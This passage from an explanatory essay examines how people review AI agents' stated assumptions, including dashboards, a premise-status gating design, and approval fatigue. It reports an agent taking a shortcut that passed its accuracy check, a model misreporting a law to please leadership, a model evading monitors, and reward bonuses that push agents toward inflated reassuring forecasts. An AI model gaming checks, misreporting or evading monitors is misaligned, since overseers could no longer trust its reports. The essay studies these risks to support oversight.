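Users are better able to check assumptions about themselves. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a dashboard that shows how a chatbot internally represents four of the user's attributes as the conversation proceeds, and gives the user some control over those representations. In a user study, the dashboard changed people's attitudes to AI and helped them see problems such as unreliability and bias. Several participants also raised privacy concerns.

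Corrected mistakes are stronger evidence than changes in attitude that seeing a model's assumptions helps people catch errors. People in a study of a dashboard that shows these assumptions are likely to look at it, but they may ignore it in everyday use. Some attributes are also easier to check than others. A user can tell at once whether a chatbot has their age wrong, but may find it harder to judge a score of 0.6 for "seeking validation".

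*Neural Transparency* (2025) describes a tool for people designing a companion chatbot. It uses the network's internal workings to predict the personality their instructions will produce. The designers misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. The tool significantly increased their trust, but it didn't change their behaviour in the ways the researchers expected.

Trust therefore rose, but the increase doesn't show that the trust was better justified. To test that, a study would include some displays with wrong predictions and check whether people trusted those less.

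### Premises with a status

All these displays leave people free to ignore what they see. In *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, Jain (2026) proposes a system that would block an action until the assumptions behind it have enough support. The system would store each premise separately, with links to its evidence and to the actions that depend on it. A premise has one of four statuses:

- **Draft:** the plan assumes it, but nobody has established it.
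- **Contested:** someone disputes it, or an observation conflicts with it.
- **Committed:** the evidence meets the standard set by the human expert.
- **Rejected:** the plan can no longer rely on it.

An important action could go ahead only if every premise it depends on is committed, or if the expert overrides the block and the system logs the risk.

In Jain's example, a physics teacher uses an AI assistant to set practice questions. A student scores 85%, above the teacher's target of 80%, so the teacher prepares to move him on. This assumes that a good score means the student can apply the idea elsewhere, but the student can't explain why two forces are equal and opposite. The assistant would mark the assumption as contested and suggest a short test in which the student explains the law and applies it to a new case.

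The expert and the assistant handle a disputed premise differently depending on its type. They reconsider a goal, investigate a causal belief, and negotiate over a rule, such as how much evidence is enough. The teacher's case involves a rule because the score was the wrong standard for deciding that the student was ready.

For the merging agent, the assumption "the manager will approve this change" would begin as a draft, with the manager's past decisions as evidence. The system would raise only disagreements that could change the decision. With the payoffs in the original example, it would raise a disagreement over whether the approval rate is 80% or 95%, but not over whether it is 93% or 95%, because merging is the better choice at either of those two rates.

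The language model could propose a change of status, but separate software would enforce the rules, so a persuasive explanation would not be enough to commit a premise. The expert could still set the standard of evidence too low or override the block out of habit.

Jain reports no experiment, but predicts that the design would lead to faster decisions of equal quality, fewer wrong acceptances and overrides, and less time spent reopening settled questions. The prediction about wrong acceptances and overrides is the most doubtful, because a "committed" label could give people false confidence, as green ticks may have done for Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants.

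### What reviewers can do in practice

Reviewers often skim. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skip or give up on an agent's displayed reasoning because there is too much of it or it takes too long to read. One said that following it closely would make them "more of a maintainer of AI". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity both identify approval fatigue, in which users start approving requests without scrutiny, as a core vulnerability. A long list of assumptions could make this fatigue worse.

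*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) cites a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Checking the work would have meant reading 7,230 words. Jain's solution is to show only the conflicting evidence, one or two ways to respond, and the premises that could change the decision. This requires the system to identify which assumptions matter. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether automatic monitors can find important assumptions that the agent hasn't shown its user.

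Passi and Singh did their own fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead, it treated one fly as representative of all of them. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted range. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's procedure.

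A list of assumptions might have exposed this error. A biologist who read "one fly represents the group" would probably have objected immediately, because the laboratory measures every fly.

Another error would be much harder to list. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The program runs normally and the graph looks plausible, but the labels describe the wrong moments. The agent is unlikely to report this assumption because it hasn't noticed making it.

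One of the scientists had a check for other errors in the same task. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so on a graph, one leg's line should rise as the other's falls. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the data or the analysis. The check takes only a glance and doesn't depend on whether the agent's account sounds sensible.

A plausible assumption can make a bad plan look better. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, people often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. In the final study, one participant gave reasonable assumptions as a reason for accepting an answer. An assumption is less likely to mislead people this way if it comes with a test. For example, the agent could replace a vague reassurance like "the manager trusts this kind of change" with "the manager approved 19 of the last 20 changes to this file,"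 which a reviewer can look up.

Passi and Singh also argue that organisations should give reviewers the time, training and authority to act on what they find. A reviewer who spots a doubtful assumption but has no authority to stop the agent can do little about it, and may still be blamed afterwards.

### When the reviewer knows no better

A reviewer may share the agent's mistake. Before the 2016 collision between a Google self-driving car and a bus, the test driver shared the car's wrong prediction that the bus would yield. Showing the driver that prediction would probably have confirmed the driver's belief. Showing how often buses had yielded in similar situations might have helped more, because the driver lacked that information.

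The merging agent's case is easier because the manager can review an assumption about their own response. But people don't predict themselves perfectly, and some users in Balepur and colleagues' study changed their minds within months.

A reviewer who can't predict how others will respond can still reduce the harm from a wrong prediction, for example by telling the agent to ask before it merges or to make the change easy to undo. Reviewers can do some of this before the work starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes how developers draft plans with their agents to agree on the main requirements.

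How much instruction people give an agent affects which of its assumptions they can see. The biologists in Passi and Singh's study debated whether to give agents brief or detailed prompts. A brief prompt left more of the method to the agent, which made its assumptions easier to see. A detailed prompt prevented some mistakes, but it took more work to write and hid what the agent would have assumed without it.

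### Rewarding assumptions that read well

Reviewers' reactions can also affect what a model learns to state. A developer might train the merging agent partly on reviewers' ratings of its stated assumptions. Reviewers would probably rate "The manager has approved similar changes before" highly whether or not it affected the agent's decision to merge. The ratings would then reward the agent for writing convincing assumptions even if it didn't act on them.

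Training a model to please someone can distort the beliefs it states. Højmark and colleagues deliberately trained a model to please leadership, and it misreported the fictional EU law. Because they trained this tendency on purpose, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces it. GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitors more successfully in some tests, which is also a concern, but this doesn't establish that training on the reasoning was the cause.

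Rewarding shared understanding creates a similar risk. Jain and Khurana (2026), in *Collaborative Causal Sensemaking*, sketch an objective for training assistants that work with experts, which in simplified form is

objective = task reward − λ₁ × difference in beliefs − λ₂ × difference in goals

λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two differences between the assistant and the expert. An assistant could reduce both differences by agreeing with everything the expert says. Jain and Khurana recognise this problem and ask how to measure alignment "without simply rewarding agreement". They suggest testing whether the expert and the assistant can predict each other's answers to "what if" questions, and whether the assistant keeps a justified view when the expert is wrong.

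For forecasts about a counterpart, a developer could avoid rewarding agreement by scoring them only against what the counterpart does. Even a small bonus for pleasing reviewers would undermine this. Suppose the training reward is

reward = *kf* − (*f* − *y*)²

Here *f* is the stated chance that the manager will approve, and *y* is 1 if the manager approves and 0 if not. The squared term is the Brier score, and *k* measures how much reviewers favour reassuring forecasts. If the true approval rate is *p*, the expected reward is highest when the agent states *p* + *k*/2. With *k* at 0.3, an agent whose manager approves 80% of merges would do best by stating 95%, even though the bonus for each extra 10 percentage points is only 0.03.

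Without the bonus, the agent would do best by stating 80%, as long as the forecast didn't affect the manager's decision, but it could still merge as though the rate were 95%. Jain also points out that the outcomes of many important decisions arrive too late to use as a training reward.

The forecast may also affect the decision it predicts, since a manager who reads that approval is 95% likely may approve the change with less scrutiny. To measure this effect, a developer could hide the forecast in a random sample of cases and compare the approval rates. In those cases, the manager would have to look for errors without seeing the agent's assumptions.
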